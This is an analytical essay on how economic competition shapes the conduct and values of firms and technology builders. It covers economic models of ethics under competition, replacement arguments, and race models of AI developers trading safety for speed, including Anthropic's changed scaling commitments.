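# How economic competition shapes the values of those who build and control technology

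## What does it mean to say that competition shapes values?

People who build powerful technology usually do so in competition with others. Firms compete for customers and capital, laboratories compete to make discoveries first, and states compete for military and economic power. Since the eighteenth century, writers have argued over how this competition affects the people involved, apart from its effect on what they produce. They have asked whether it makes people more or less honest, whether it changes what sort of person succeeds, and whether it leads an organisation founded for one purpose to serve another. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because the leading companies warn of serious risks from the systems they are competing to build.

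One of those companies, Anthropic, promised in 2023 to pause development if its models reached the next level of capability before it had adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research institute GovAI. The company withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a "collective action problem", in which a developer that stopped alone would let competitors with weaker protections set the pace.

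The company may have changed its conduct without changing what it wanted. Its leaders may have come to believe that restraint by one company alone is useless. The cautious people may have left or lost the argument. Or staying ahead may have become a goal in itself. The published text is consistent with all of these possibilities.

### Values, conduct and stated commitments

A person's values are the things they want for their own sake and would give up other things to keep. Conduct is what the person does, and a stated commitment is what they promise to do. All three terms apply to organisations too. Values, conduct and commitments can easily conflict. For example, a factory owner who hates child labour may employ children because every competitor does, and may also publish a code of ethics.

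Hardly anyone will uphold a value no matter how much they must give up, so competition can change what people do without changing what they want. Suppose a baker would give up a tenth of her profit to avoid adulterating her flour, but not half. If cheaper rivals raise the cost of using pure flour from a tenth of her profit to half, she will start adulterating it, even though her preferences are the same. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a version of this that works through income. Where unethical conduct cuts costs, competition drives down prices, which lowers entrepreneurs' incomes and makes them willing to pay less for ethical conduct.

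Stated commitments are poor evidence of values. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2014) found that 85% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a section on their website about their principles, but how often and how prominently a firm advertised its values had no significant correlation with its performance. The paper also used surveys of employees at more than 1,000 American firms. Firms whose employees saw management as having more integrity were modestly more productive and profitable. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived integrity was associated with an increase of 0.09 standard deviations in profitability, though the economists warn that the correlation does not prove a cause.

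A promise with a definite trigger, like Anthropic's, commits a company to more than a web page about integrity does, because outsiders can tell when the company breaks it. Even so, if publishing a commitment is weak evidence of a firm's values, withdrawing it is also weak evidence that those values have changed.

### Four claims and a test

"Competition shapes values" can mean any of four things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

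1. The conduct claim: competition changes what people do while their values stay fixed. The baker is an example.
2. The selection claim: competition changes who holds power. No individual's values move, but scrupulous firms close or sell out, and the more ruthless candidate gets the promotion.
3. The motive claim: competition changes what people come to want or believe. Someone who once cut corners reluctantly now sees nothing wrong with it, or has acquired a taste for winning.
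4. The objective claim: competition changes what an organisation is officially for. Directors rewrite the charter, or partners turn their firm into a listed company that answers to shareholders.

One question does most of the work of telling them apart. If the rivalry ended tomorrow, would the old conduct return?

One way to tell what competition has changed in an organisation is to ask whether its old conduct would return if the pressure eased. If only conduct has changed, it would return about as fast as the organisation could manage, because behaving well would be no harder than it was before. If competition has selected different leaders, the old conduct would not return until somebody replaced them, because they never held the old values. If the same people are in charge but their motives have changed, it would not return either. If the organisation's objective has changed, the staff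 may be eager to go back but find that the charter, or their duty to investors, forbids it. A return to the old conduct therefore suggests that only conduct had changed, while the lack of one calls for checking whether the people and the charter are still the same.

The economics of incentives has a similar distinction. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012), a survey of fifty experiments, separates two ways a material incentive can affect people's motives. When preferences are "state-dependent", people have a range of motives, from spiteful to generous, and the situation brings out one or another. When preferences are "endogenous", the incentive affects how people acquire and revise their preferences, so they want different things afterward.

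The economist Thomas Schelling recalled that when he worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s, the chairman would suggest continuing on Saturday morning if a Friday meeting ran late. Nobody objected, since everyone felt the work was important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". Schelling's recollection doesn't show whether they would have resumed if the President had withdrawn the order. If they had, the pay had suppressed the staff's sense that the work was important only while it was on offer. If they had not, the staff had learned to see their Saturdays differently.

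Motives that change with a person's situation belong under the claim that competition changes conduct, since the old motives return when the old situation does. The distinction matters even if the rivalry never ends, because the remedies differ. An enforceable agreement among rivals can correct conduct that changed only because of pressure, but it does much less about people who no longer want what the agreement protects.

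The test has practical weaknesses. Researchers can rarely end a rivalry to see what happens, so the evidence usually has to come from periods when competition eases, such as when one competitor gains a secure lead. A firm may also fail to return to its old conduct for reasons other than a change in values. It may have dismissed the staff who knew how to do the careful work, or signed contracts that assume the faster pace.

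In an appendix to its 2026 policy, Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level could make such an argument, Anthropic would match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. The company is in effect making the conduct claim about itself. But a stated commitment is weaker evidence than a sacrifice a company makes while its rivals continue developing. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models in November 2026. How much that reveals about its values depends on how much it loses by pausing.

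The four claims are hard to separate after the fact, as data from ordinary business show. When Greg Smith resigned as a vice president at Goldman Sachs, he wrote in the *New York Times* that he could see virtually no trace of the culture he had loved. In a later book he seemed to blame the bank's conversion from a partnership into a listed company. The bank disputed his account. Guiso and colleagues, who retell the episode, found that listed firms in their data scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on perceived integrity than similar private firms. Being listed may push honest managers into conduct they dislike, bring in different managers, lead the same managers to think in share prices, or make shareholder value the official purpose. Firms that list may also have differed from the start. Comparing listed and private firms is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

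### Three kinds of competition

In ordinary market competition, many sellers pursue many buyers, and the second-best baker still sells bread. The rivals want something from a third party, the customer, and can get it only by offering something in return. The sociologist Georg Simmel called this a "fight against a fellowman for a third one". The economist Albert Hirschman quotes the passage at length in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982).

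In a winner-take-all contest, such as a race for a patent, whoever comes first or does best gets most or all of the prize, so a competitor who is slightly late can end up with nothing.

When the rivals are states, no court can make both sides keep a bargain, and each side's strength is itself a threat to the other. There may also be no customer to please.

A company can be in all three at once. Anthropic sells to customers, competes to have the leading model, and has a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That last goal is zero-sum, since one side can be first only if the other is not. The same essay describes great benefits that AI could bring in medicine and poverty reduction, which many countries could share.

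We can define the terms exactly with an example that uses invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, can each work carefully or rush. A developer's payoff is how good the result is for that developer, leaving aside any wish to beat the other.

| What they do | A's payoff | B's payoff | Sum | A's relative payoff (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| A takes care, B rushes | 2 | 7 | 9 | −5 |
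| A rushes, B takes care | 7 | 2 | 9 | +5 |
| Both rush | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

This situation is positive-sum because the total varies and both developers can gain together. Moving from the last row to the first takes each from 3 to 6. They may still fail to get there, because each developer gets one point more by rushing, whether the other takes care (7 rather than 6) or rushes (3 rather than 2). But both would welcome an agreement to take care if someone could enforce it.

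Now suppose that each developer cares only about its relative payoff, its own result minus the other's. Whatever A gains on that measure B loses, so the situation has become zero-sum. The first and last rows are now equally good for both developers, because neither is ahead in those rows, and so neither has any reason to sign the agreement. The technology and the original payoffs are the same as before, and only the developers' goals have changed.

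Winner-take-all contests make this difference hard to see. If the winner gets a fixed prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, a developer who cares only about its own result must beat the other to get anything, so it behaves much like one who enjoys beating people. An observer watching two companies race for such a prize learns little about whether either values winning for its own sake.

### Two old answers

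Hirschman described the two classic views of how markets affect morals and complained that their supporters had almost always ignored each other.

Hirschman called the older view the *doux-commerce* thesis, from the French for "gentle commerce". Montesquieu stated it in the mid-eighteenth century: "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle". Hirschman found contemporaries vague about the mechanism, perhaps because it seemed obvious to them. The most detailed account he could find was in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704. Ricard argued that a merchant learns to be prudent, reserved and honest because his living depends on his credit with present and future acquaintances. He wrote that the merchant flees vice, "or at least his demeanor exhibits decency and seriousness", which leaves open whether commerce improves the merchant's values or only his conduct.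 David Hume and Adam Smith went further and said that commerce and industry spread hard work, frugality, punctuality and honesty.

The opposite view, which Hirschman named the self-destruction thesis, is that the market erodes the moral foundations it depends on. Marx supplied only part of this argument. He and Engels described capitalism reducing family, love and patriotism to money relations, but Marx expected economic crises and revolution to bring the system down, so his prediction relied little on moral decline. Conservatives had complained about dissolving social bonds a century before him. Later critics argued that this moral erosion threatened capitalism's survival. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that capitalism encourages a critical habit of mind that discredits kings and popes and then turns against private property. Max Horkheimer, writing in the same decade, held that self-interest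 had reduced reason to a tool for choosing means, leaving it unable to judge ends. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that a contractual economy needs truth, trust and restraint, which it inherited from earlier societies and their religions, and that the pursuit of individual advantage wears them away.

Schumpeter and Horkheimer made the motive claim about a whole society. Hirsch mixed it with something closer to the conduct claim. Hirschman wanted Hirsch to explain in more detail how the market acts on values, the same objection he had made to Montesquieu's generation.

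Hirschman concluded that both theses are very probably true at once. Constant trading breeds trust and attention to other people, but it also spreads calculation into the rest of life. He compared this to a business that has income and outgoings at the same time. In his account, the moral basis of a market society is "constantly depleted and replenished", and a crisis comes only when depletion outpaces replenishment, for reasons that should be specifiable. Hirschman argued from the history of ideas and did not measure either effect. His argument shifts the question from whether competition civilises or corrupts to when each effect is stronger.

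He gave one clue to those conditions when he argued that the softening effect depends on bargaining, repeated dealings and people getting to know one another. These count as lapses from the economist's ideal of perfect competition, in which anonymous buyers and sellers take the going price and need never meet again, so the effect cannot arise there. If he was right, the number of competitors matters less than whether they expect to face the same customers and partners next year. Bakers expect this, but developers who believe that a single race will decide everything have less reason to.

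Hirschman also did not think that trade reliably makes relations between states gentler. Montesquieu and his followers had hoped that commerce would restrain sovereigns and keep the peace. By the early twentieth century that hope had plainly failed, and J. A. Hobson, Rosa Luxemburg and Lenin were arguing that capitalism itself drives the great powers into rivalry and war. Schumpeter, writing during the First World War, replied that capitalism left to itself could lead only to peace, and that the conflict came from an older, warlike mentality that capitalism had been too weak to displace.

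## When does market competition make a firm give up something its owners value?

Shleifer argues that falling prices can lead firms to employ children, pay bribes or manipulate their accounts even when their owners dislike these practices, which critics often blame on greed. He assumes that owners treat ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises. Falling prices reduce owners' income, leaving them less to spend on ethical conduct. Each owner who gives in can then lower her price, which adds to the pressure on those who haven't.

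Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 units a year. Each unit costs 8 to make with adult workers and 6 with child labour, and the owner will give up at most a quarter of her income to avoid employing children. At a price of 20, she could earn 1,400 with child labour and 1,200 without it. Avoiding child labour costs her 200 of the 1,400, so she employs only adults. If competition pushes the price down to 10, she could earn 400 with child labour and 200 without it. Avoiding child labour still costs 200, but that is now half of what she could earn, so she employs children. Like the baker who adulterates her flour, she acts differently even though her values are the same.

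Her tipping point is a price of 14, where the 200 she gives up by not employing children is a quarter of the 800 she could earn. Between 14 and 8, she could still run the clean factory at a profit but chooses to employ children. Below 8, the clean factory loses money on every unit, so she must employ children or close. Owners in either position may say they had no choice, but this is true only below 8. If she closes, competition has removed her from the market instead of changing what she does.

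Child labour is the first of Shleifer's five examples. He adds that families compete too, since parents who send their children to work gain an advantage over other families. His second example is corruption. A firm that pays a bribe to reduce its tax bill lowers its costs and takes business from honest competitors, whereas a firm that pays a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to raises its costs and has a reason to complain. The third and fourth examples are executive pay and earnings manipulation during the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. Companies bid up the pay of executives who could talk up the share price, and they manipulated their reported earnings, because an inflated share price made it cheaper to raise money and harder for a rival to buy them. The fifth is the commercialisation of universities, which use the profits from sport and sponsored research to compete for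 staff and students. Shleifer offers these as illustrations and does not measure how much of each practice competition explains.

He doubts the usual remedies. Customers may eventually turn against shoes made by children, but a subcontractor who refuses to hire children will probably go out of business first. Moral appeals work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike or the richest universities. Regulation works poorly where the state is weak.

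Even so, Shleifer expects competition to improve ethical conduct in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and richer societies can afford more ethical behaviour and better law enforcement. He expects values to change too, since moral views tend to become less tribal as societies grow richer. But these changes happen across a whole society, and an owner in a crowded industry may see none of the growth in her own margins, so the improvement has to reach her through her customers or the law. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, also considers it debatable whether wealthier people are more ethical.

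### Why thinner margins may change nothing

By contrast, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) find in *The Morality of Markets* that, under fairly general conditions, the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically firms behave. They call this the irrelevance result.

The disagreement is partly about how owners value ethics. In Shleifer's model, the owner spends a share of her income on ethical conduct. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, she puts a money value on the harm done by each unit she sells, and that value doesn't depend on how rich she is. Suppose the manufacturer would pay 3 per unit to avoid employing children. Since avoiding it costs only 2, she does so whether the price is 20 or 10. If new competitors take half of her customers, the total cost of avoiding child labor halves, but so does the harm she avoids, so her decision is the same.

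The harder case is one where customers prefer the unethical product. A patient may want opioids that a careful doctor would refuse, an official may want a bribe, and a buyer may fall for a misleading advertisement. Here ethics costs the firm customers, and one would expect fierce competition to make that loss unbearable. Dewatripont and Tirole let each firm choose both its price and its level of ethics, *a*, and show that it picks the level at which

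α × W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

On the left, W′(a) is the social benefit per unit of being slightly more ethical, and α is the weight the owner gives that benefit relative to profit. On the right, c′(a) is the extra production cost per unit, and φ′(a) is the price cut needed to keep customers who would prefer a less scrupulous firm. The equation does not include the number of competitors or how readily customers switch.

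This is because two effects cancel out. More competition makes a careful doctor lose more patients to lax ones, but it also lowers fees, so she loses less money on each one. In the simplest version, with identical firms and a fixed number of buyers, the effects cancel exactly. If a firm would lose 2% of its customers by raising its price 1%, half of its price will be profit margin, and if it would lose 10%, a tenth will be. In both cases, the percentage of customers lost multiplied by the margin's share of the price equals one, so the firm loses the same amount of money by being a little more ethical.

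The result depends on three assumptions. Owners must care about consequences, so that harming twice as many people counts as twice as bad. The cost of behaving ethically must rise in proportion to output. And firms must be free to change their prices.

Without the first assumption, competition can make a value either easier or harder to keep. A doctor might object to signing false sick notes just as strongly whether she signs few or many. If new doctors open practices and she has fewer patients, refusing to sign costs her less money. If competition instead drives other doctors out and her practice grows, refusing costs her more.

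The common fear that competition worsens conduct can be right where a regulator fixes the fee, as for taxis, notaries and some doctors. A firm there cannot win customers by charging less, so it has to offer more of the conduct they want. More competition therefore makes conduct worse if customers want laxity, and better if they want ethical conduct.

### The most ethical firms are the most exposed

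A firm also has to cover its costs, which limits how far it can cut prices. Most owners in Dewatripont and Tirole's model never reach that limit, because they still make some profit at the level of ethics they prefer. A very ethical owner may reach it, because she wants to win customers from less scrupulous rivals even at a loss, to reduce the harm those rivals do. But she cannot sell below cost for long. Once her price is down to cost, she can keep customers who prefer laxity only by becoming more lax herself.

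Non-profits are in the same position, since they have no profit margin to give up. When customers prefer laxity and competition is intense, all suppliers end up behaving like the least ethical one. A single profit-seeking entrant can be enough to lower ethical standards in a market that previously contained only non-profits. Dewatripont and Tirole connect this prediction with evidence on non-profit hospitals. Even then, workers and investors who accept lower pay or returns to be associated with an ethical firm still have influence, because they lower that firm's costs. Dewatripont and Tirole recommend protecting non-profits from intense profit-seeking competition, but leaving competition policy in general as it is.

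Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think this exception matters much more than Dewatripont and Tirole allow. In their numerical example, two firms sell to customers who value ethics, but only one of the owners has a conscience. Her firm chooses an ethics level of 1.75 as long as it can do so without losing money, while the other firm always chooses 1. As competition intensifies, the need to break even lowers her firm's level to 1.57, then 1.34, then 1.11. Competition thus reduces what she can add on her own account, even though the customers also value ethics.

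The critics also point out that even if more competition in a market leaves firms' conduct unchanged, as the irrelevance result holds, that conduct could be poor at either level of competition. They cite the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1991 that perfect competition rules out any virtue that costs money, and that society should not want company managers choosing its moral goals. In his view, a responsible firm does not undermine the regulations a democracy adopts.

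Which model fits better probably depends on the owner. A family close to losing its factory may well decide it can no longer afford to act ethically, as Shleifer supposes. For shareholders with small stakes in many companies, one company's lower profit hardly changes their income, so Dewatripont and Tirole's assumption seems more natural. But in both models, an owner determined to behave much better than her rivals is in trouble if the market leaves almost no profit margin.

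### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

People who work in a harmful trade often defend themselves by arguing that if they refused, somebody else would do the same thing, so their refusal would achieve nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this "replacement argument" in the 1970s. *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes on his paper, gives the example of someone offered a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. That person may think it would be better if nobody did such work, but also that turning the job down would make no difference.

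A firm is sometimes right that if it refuses a sale, a competitor will make it. If ten arms makers are each willing to supply a dictator who wants one shipment of rifles, a refusal by any one of them changes only who gets paid. But if all ten refuse, the dictator gets no rifles. The argument takes the other firms' conduct as given, so it can be true for each firm even though together they cause all of the harm. A binding agreement or a law can therefore stop the sale when a single firm's refusal can't.

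In other cases the argument is false, or only partly true. It requires rivals who can expand and who would do the work just as well and just as harmfully. If a firm withdraws 100 units from sale and its rivals supply only 80 more, total sales fall by 20. Dewatripont and Tirole describe a market in which firms commit to quantities before they sell, and rivals do not increase their output when one firm becomes more ethical.

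Jobs also vary in how easily people can be replaced. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which he says hires as many qualified people as it can find, so someone who turns down an offer there does not free a place for anyone else. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that had itself promoted the replaceability argument, notes in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that people unusually well suited to a job are hard to replace. It also points out that the argument shows that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller.

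The argument can also become true because people act on it. Suppose doctors' fees are fixed, and a doctor could attract patients by prescribing opioids freely. She would do real harm if those patients came from careful colleagues, but if they came from doctors who already overprescribe, she could tell herself that they would have got the pills anyway. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each doctor who becomes lax makes it easier for others to justify doing the same, and the same market can settle into either a careful norm or a careless one. Glover described a similar effect, which he called a spiral. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) illustrates it with a political party that loses votes because people have stopped expecting it to win. One more vote for the party seems useless but helps slow the decline. Glover also discussed how it can be unfair not to do one's part even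 when doing it would not change the outcome.

Anthropic said it gave up its promise to pause because less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. This is a stronger version of the replacement argument, since it implies that stopping alone would make things worse. Whether it is correct depends on how quickly other developers would take Anthropic's place and how much less careful they are. Even if it is correct, it is not a reason to oppose all developers stopping together.

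The irrelevance result can hold even if the replacement argument is true. An owner in that model can believe that every customer she loses will go to someone worse. She can still keep her customers by selling a cleaner product at a lower price, so nobody replaces her. The argument has force when she cannot do that, because her price is fixed or already at cost, or because the product itself is harmful.

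### Few firms or many

Scandals occur in markets with many firms and in markets with few. Thanassoulis notes that more than 6,600 firms were active in the British market where sellers pushed unsuitable payment protection insurance on borrowers, while between 7 and 18 banks set LIBOR, the benchmark interest rate at the center of another scandal. He built a model to identify which markets are vulnerable to which kinds of misconduct.

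In the model, firms set their prices, customers choose a firm, and each owner then secretly decides how far to cheat. She weighs the extra profit against her guilt and the risk of a fine, which takes a share of her profits. The extra profit, the guilt and the expected fine all grow with the number of customers, but the expected fine also grows with the margin on each. When new competitors arrive and margins fall, the expected fine shrinks relative to the extra profit from cheating, and misconduct rises. In a market where firms already cheat, each £1 off the margin adds 50p to what the firm makes per customer by cheating. If customers lose more than twice what the firm gains from cheating, the extra misconduct hurts them more than the lower price helps them, though they may still benefit from having more firms to choose from.

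Conscience never weakens in this model. What changes is how much the owner stands to lose if the regulator catches her.

New competitors sometimes raise a firm's margins. In what Thanassoulis calls niche markets, such as credit cards, firms respond to new competitors by letting bargain-hunters go and charging their most loyal customers more. Their margins rise, so the fine deters them more and misconduct falls. In what he calls mass markets, firms cut prices to win customers back.

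He also separates misconduct that people weigh up calmly from misconduct that provokes an emotional recoil. He guesses that mis-selling is the first type and money laundering the second, but says it is an open question which type other financial misconduct belongs to. In the model, the recoil is equally strong whether the owner cheats ten customers or ten thousand, so a small firm in a crowded market cannot gain enough from cheating to make up for it.

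| Type of market | How people react to the misconduct | Few firms | Many firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Weigh it up | Clean | Misconduct |
| Mass | Recoil from it | Clean | Clean |
| Niche | Weigh it up | Misconduct | Clean |
| Niche | Recoil from it | Misconduct | Clean |

With a middling number of firms and misconduct that people recoil from, the same market can end up clean or corrupt.

Only one of the four rows matches the popular belief that more competition means worse behaviour. That row is important, though, because it describes markets where many small firms sell much the same thing and the wrongdoing is of a kind that people can talk themselves into. Thanassoulis suggests that professional training could help in such markets by teaching people to treat a trade-off as a rule that they either keep or break. This would change how people see the act without changing how much firms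 compete.

Good behaviour can also spread in his model. Suppose two firms in a mass market both cheat, and one gets a more ethical owner. She cheats less and has to charge more. Her rival can then raise its price too, which gives it more to lose from a fine, so it also cheats less. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, by contrast, the unscrupulous firm can make the ethical one behave worse. This is because the ethical owner in their model is already selling at cost, while Thanassoulis's can afford to raise her price and lose some customers.

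### Customers who pay for ethics

Most of the cases so far involve customers who want the misconduct or fail to notice it, but people often pay to avoid it. Parents pay more for a safer car seat, and a manufacturer with a reputation for unsafe ones will lose customers to competitors. *Market, Ethics, and Morality* (2026) argues more generally that a firm that wants to maximise its lifetime profit will adopt the ethical practices its customers value, even if its owners care only about money. Dewatripont and Tirole agree in part. They expect competition to improve conduct in markets like the one for fair-trade goods, where buyers gain nothing from the ethical practice except the knowledge that they supported it.

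This works only if customers care enough to pay. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option, about 2% of buyers took them.

The irrelevance result also assumes that customers can tell which firms behave well. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, suppose instead that customers can see only the average conduct of an industry. An ethical firm then pays the whole cost of its good behaviour but shares the reward with its competitors. Suppose customers would pay 10 more per unit for an improvement in one firm's conduct if they could see it. A monopolist can charge the full 10 more. One of five firms raises the industry average by only a fifth as much, so it can charge 2 more, and one of a hundred can charge 0.1 more. So the more competitors there are, the less each firm does to please ethical customers. (If customers prefer bad conduct, more competitors mean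 better conduct.) Credible labels help because they let customers identify the firm responsible. The effect of the owner's own conscience doesn't change, because it never depended on what customers could see.

Suspicious customers can partly protect themselves even without labels. In Thanassoulis's model, if enough customers understand that a very low price is a sign of cheating, and the cheating is harmful enough, a firm gains nothing by undercutting its honest competitors, so firms stay honest.

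Even well-informed customers pay mainly for their own protection, and the people harmed by a factory's smoke are often not the people buying its products. *Market, Ethics, and Morality* therefore overestimates customers when it holds that competitive markets, together with institutions such as the courts, prevent problems like harm to third parties. A business that buys an AI system will pay for one that keeps its data private and does not delete its files, and competition between developers should make systems better at both. But the harm from a catastrophe would fall almost entirely on people who were not party to the sale, so a developer that spends money to reduce a small chance of one can recover very little of the cost from its customers.

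## When does rivalry make beating the other side the goal?

In a winner-take-all contest, a firm's owners may spend or risk a great deal to beat their rivals even if they have no desire to beat anyone for its own sake. Winning can later become a goal in itself if owners find that a manager who wants to win earns them more than one who wants profit, or if only firms that out-earn their rivals survive.

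### What rivals spend on a prize that only one can win

Economists call a rivalry a "contest" when every player pays for their own efforts but only one gets the prize. In the simplest version, each player's chance of winning equals their share of total spending, as if they were buying lottery tickets. Suppose two companies want a contract worth 100. If each spends 25, each has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 25. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone. A company that raised its spending to 35 would win 58% of the time, but the extra 8 in expected winnings would not cover the extra 10 in costs. Together, the companies spend 50, half the contract's value.

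With *n* equal players, total spending is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize. Three companies would spend a total of 67 on the contract. Ten would spend 90, leaving each with an expected gain of 1. Cornes and Hartley (2001) showed that under fairly general conditions, total spending approaches the full value of the prize when there are many players, even if the players differ. Players who care only about their own results can therefore spend nearly as much as the prize is worth.

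Unlike a lottery, which an underdog can win, an "all-pay auction" always goes to the highest spender, and the others still lose what they spent. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, note that economists use it widely to model research races and political contests. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *AI Governance*, uses a close relative, the war of attrition, in which both sides keep raising the risk until one gives up, to ask how much risk two great powers might run in a race for AI. Dafoe reports that each player typically loses the equivalent of a third of the prize's expected value. By that reasoning, a leader who thought winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

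That figure of a third assumes "private values", meaning that each player knows what the prize is worth to them but not to the other. Suppose each player's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, averaging 100. A player who values the prize at 40 will probably lose, and spends only 4 in the all-pay auction. One who values it at 200 spends 100, and the average spending across all values is 33.

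If both players know that the prize is worth exactly 100 to each of them, neither has a reason to hold back in this way. A rival could top any predictable bid by a penny, so each has to bid at random. In equilibrium, every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A bid of 60 then wins 60% of the time and brings in 60 on average, which is what it cost. The same is true of every other bid. On average, each player spends 50 and the two together spend 100, the full value of the prize.

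| Contest for a prize worth 100 on average | Each spends | Total spent | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, two players | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Lottery, ten players | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| All-pay auction, two players, private values | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| All-pay auction, two players, same known value | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Dafoe's estimate of one third may therefore be too low for a race between powers that agree on what is at stake. He gives other reasons to expect worse. Leaders would be facing the situation for the first time, with risks that no one has experienced. They may also be overconfident, or "place intrinsic value on relative outcomes or winning". People in laboratory contests commonly spend more than the equilibrium amount, which could be because some of them enjoy winning or because they simply misjudge.

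All of these figures are based on the assumption that second place is worth nothing. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a disagreement over whether this would be true of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. One view is that rivals would invest and imitate until the leader lost its early advantage, as they have with earlier technologies, while the other is that AGI could let the leader stay ahead permanently. If the first view is right, the case for racing regardless of the consequences is much weaker.

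### Cutting safety to come first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams compete by giving up safety. This exposes everyone to the result, whereas money spent in a contest is lost only to the spender.

Each of *n* teams has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill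 rather than on skipping precautions.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, which Armstrong and his co-authors thought was close to the real situation of AI researchers at the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

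s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety, if the formula comes to more than 1.

When μ is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take complete precautions, and the chance of disaster with five teams drops to 60%.

Extra teams are dangerous in this model because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry that its own AI will be the one that fails, while cutting corners still improves its chances by as much as before. Enmity adds to the danger by making losing worse. Without it, every team takes complete precautions however many competitors it has, so all the danger in the model comes from caring who wins. A company that would lose its market to the winner can have high enmity (*e*) even if it doesn't dislike its rivals.

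Disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know more about their own or each other's skill. If every team knows every other team's skill, the leading team cuts its precautions until overtaking it would be too risky for the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2 it takes only a fifth of the full precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, two teams with μ and *e* at 1 face a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 50% when they know neither team's skill. The chance is also 67% if each team knows only its own skill, because weak teams then take more risks to catch up.

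Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. This is because only weak teams take risks, and the best team in a larger group is less likely to be weak. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

### Firms that race for something they would rather nobody built

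*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe but delays arrival. Being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe hits every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its budget into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

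When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose AGI is equally likely to work or to end in catastrophe. The firm that builds it gains 100 if it works and loses 150 if it doesn't, so building it is worth −25 on average. If a rival builds it instead, the firm gains nothing when it works and still loses 150 when it doesn't, an average of −75. The firm would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if someone is going to, it would rather do it itself. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Every firm in the race can correctly make this version of the replacement argument, in which a rival will build AGI if the firm doesn't and the firm also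 gains by being first.

The model would also explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. Rules that bind every company would free them from a race they dislike. But people who only wanted to win might say the same things in public, so the model shows only that such leaders could be sincere.

The economists consider several government policies. Having fewer firms reduces the pressure to hurry. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make catastrophe less likely because the firms spend part of them on safety, but past the critical number of firms, extra resources make it more likely. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but raise it when there are few. Dziuda suggests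 limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

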